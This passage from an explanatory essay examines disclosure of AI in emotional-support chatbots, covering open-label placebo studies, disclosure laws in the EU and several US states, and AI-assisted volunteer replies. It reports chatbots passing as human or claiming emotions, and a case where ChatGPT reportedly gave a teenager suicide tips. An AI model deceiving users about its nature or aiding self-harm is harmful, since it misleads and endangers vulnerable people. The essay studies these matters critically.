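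Placebos can also work when patients know they are taking them. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues studied 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. They gave some of them placebo pills, telling them that the pills were inactive but that placebo effects can be powerful. After three weeks, 59% of this group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got no pills. Participants knew which group they were in, so hope or politeness may have influenced their answers. The trial also had no group that received the pills deceptively, so it can't show whether deception would have helped more. But it suggests that a treatment can keep some of its benefit when patients know what it is and have a reason to expect help.

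A chatbot could do the same by saying that it is a program and that many people feel better after using one. That would be true, and the students who expected ListenerBot to help did rate it more favourably. But open-label placebos are a poor guide to sympathy in one respect, because a patient can believe in a placebo effect without believing in the drug, while "I care about you" may lose its meaning if the speaker cannot care.

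The best exception is one that users authorise. A service could ask, "Some replies may come from AI. Would you like us to tell you which ones?" Someone who says no has made an informed choice, much as participants in an experiment can agree to have some details withheld until the end. This answers the objection about consent, and fills the gap in the earlier argument, better than any appeal to kindness. But users would then have some doubt about every message, including those written by people, and might get little of the comfort they hoped for. They should be able to change their mind at any point, and the service should never hide the source in a crisis. Even with those safeguards, the arrangement might be illegal.

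### What the law requires in December 2026

The rules differ in which chatbots they cover and in how often they require a reminder.

| Place | What people must learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | That they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction |
| California, all users of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | No set time |
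| California, users known to be minors | That they are interacting with AI, with a reminder to take a break | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
| Utah | That a mental-health chatbot is AI and not human | Before access, after more than seven days away, and whenever they ask |
| New York | That an AI companion is not human | At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues |
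| Illinois | That a therapist will use AI with a recorded or transcribed session, and why | Beforehand, in writing, with the client's consent |
| Nevada | No notice, because AI may not provide mental healthcare | — |

The European duty to tell users they are talking to an AI is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026. The article has no exception for users who would prefer not to know. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for machine-readable marks on the output of older systems, and it ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

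Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the "obvious" exception would apply only where an average member of the likely audience has almost no doubt that they are talking to an AI. A service cannot hide its disclosure in the terms and conditions or rely on the word "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but services should repeat it periodically where users may be in distress or become attached, as with AI companions. The chatbot must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, though the article already binds companies.

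Experiments with false labels can continue, because the Act excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. A company can't use this exclusion to test a deceptive version of a product on its customers.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Whether a service must disclose that its chatbot is artificial depends on what a reasonable person would believe. A site can lawfully omit the disclosure if everybody knows the chatbot is artificial, but the same omission can be unlawful if the site promises "real people". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

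California is about to change its rules for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) deletes the three-hour rule. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must give them repeated, age-appropriate notices and take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws, minors will get only the general notice until July.

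Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) sets the most specific schedule for when mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are not human, and the Utah Code (2026) keeps the same wording. But Mondaq's *New Utah AI laws change disclosure requirements and identity protections* explains that Utah excludes technology that only provides scripted output. The European guidelines also exclude simple rule-based replies. A template chatbot such as the Amsterdam one might therefore be exempt from both rules, even though its users reportedly did best when they believed it was human.

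New York's companion law has applied since November 2025. Illinois and Nevada instead restricted AI therapy itself in 2025, even when users are told they are talking to an AI. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with clients but exempts peer support. Nevada forbids AI systems to provide mental or behavioural healthcare or to claim that they can, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

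### Choice, wording and timing

The simplest way to keep the benefit without deceiving users is to offer both kinds of partner. AI support works best for people who chose it, and Rubin and colleagues found that many others will wait for a human. A service could reply at once with a labelled chatbot while keeping the user's place in the queue for a volunteer, so the user wouldn't have to give up human attention to get quick relief. However, offering a human would also deceive users if the queue never moved.

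A disclosure can also include users' options, as in "I'm an AI program, not a person. I can help you think this through now, or you can wait for a volunteer." It could add that a program won't think badly of them, which may help people who fear judgement, but it shouldn't suggest that nobody else will see the conversation unless that is true.

After a service discloses that it is an AI, its messages should be consistent with that disclosure. Labeling a message as human matters least when the message expresses understanding, so "You had promised her you'd be there" loses little of its effect when it comes from an AI. "I know how you feel" contradicts the disclosure and may remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's coming rule against chatbots claiming emotions to children also gives designers a reason to avoid such messages.

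Deciding when to tell users they are talking to a chatbot is harder. European and Utah law require a service to tell people before it comforts them. Later reminders could interrupt someone describing a painful experience, but rare ones may have no effect. A fixed schedule can also be poorly suited to how people use a service. Sessions with the companion PAIR typically lasted under three minutes, so a reminder set for three hours into a session would almost never appear. Someone who used PAIR every day would see the notice only once under Utah's rule, unless they asked, but would see it every day under New York's.

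A small permanent label beside the text box avoids the interruption, and the European guidelines recommend combining one with an opening message where appropriate. They also warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing notices that are always there. Designers could therefore repeat the disclosure in words when it matters most, such as when a user asks the chatbot to keep a promise, speaks of it as a friend who would miss them, or mentions suicide. After a mention of suicide, the reminder is useful mainly because it tells the user that no person has seen the message yet and that they can reach one now.

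### Human helpers with AI assistance

A service could also keep a human in the conversation and let AI improve what that person writes. The best-known early test involved HAILEY, a tool that suggested changes to replies drafted by 300 volunteers from the peer-support platform TalkLife. Scientific American reports that nearly half of the readers preferred the assisted replies, which scored about 20% higher for empathy. Only about 37% preferred the unassisted replies, and some had no preference.

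HAILEY predates ChatGPT, so its results are weak evidence of how much a current model could help. The trial also compared how replies read and did not measure whether a distressed person felt better. Koko's helpers could have the AI write the whole message, but the trial suggests that a volunteer can get useful help without doing so.

A service whose human helpers use AI to write messages still has to decide whether to tell users. Reis and colleagues found that readers rated medical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from a human working with AI, almost as much as when it was labelled as coming from AI alone. But they kept the text the same, whereas AI assistance is meant to improve it. Koko's recipients reportedly preferred the assisted messages despite a notice that AI had helped write them, which could mean that better wording outweighed the effect of disclosure.

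Under the European guidelines, a service need not tell people that AI generated a reply if a human properly reviewed it and sent it as the main partner in the conversation. The possibility of human review is not enough. Koko's helpers could edit or reject every suggestion, but replies went out in well under a minute, so some helpers probably did little more than press "send". Nevada is stricter with professionals, who may use AI only for administrative work.

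A service can be more open than the law requires. The notice "A volunteer wrote this, with wording suggestions from AI" is accurate if the volunteer read the person's account and decided what to say. If the volunteer only approved a finished draft, the notice should say that AI wrote the message and a volunteer checked it. Messages with that second notice will probably comfort people less, which gives the service a reason to let its volunteers do more of the writing.
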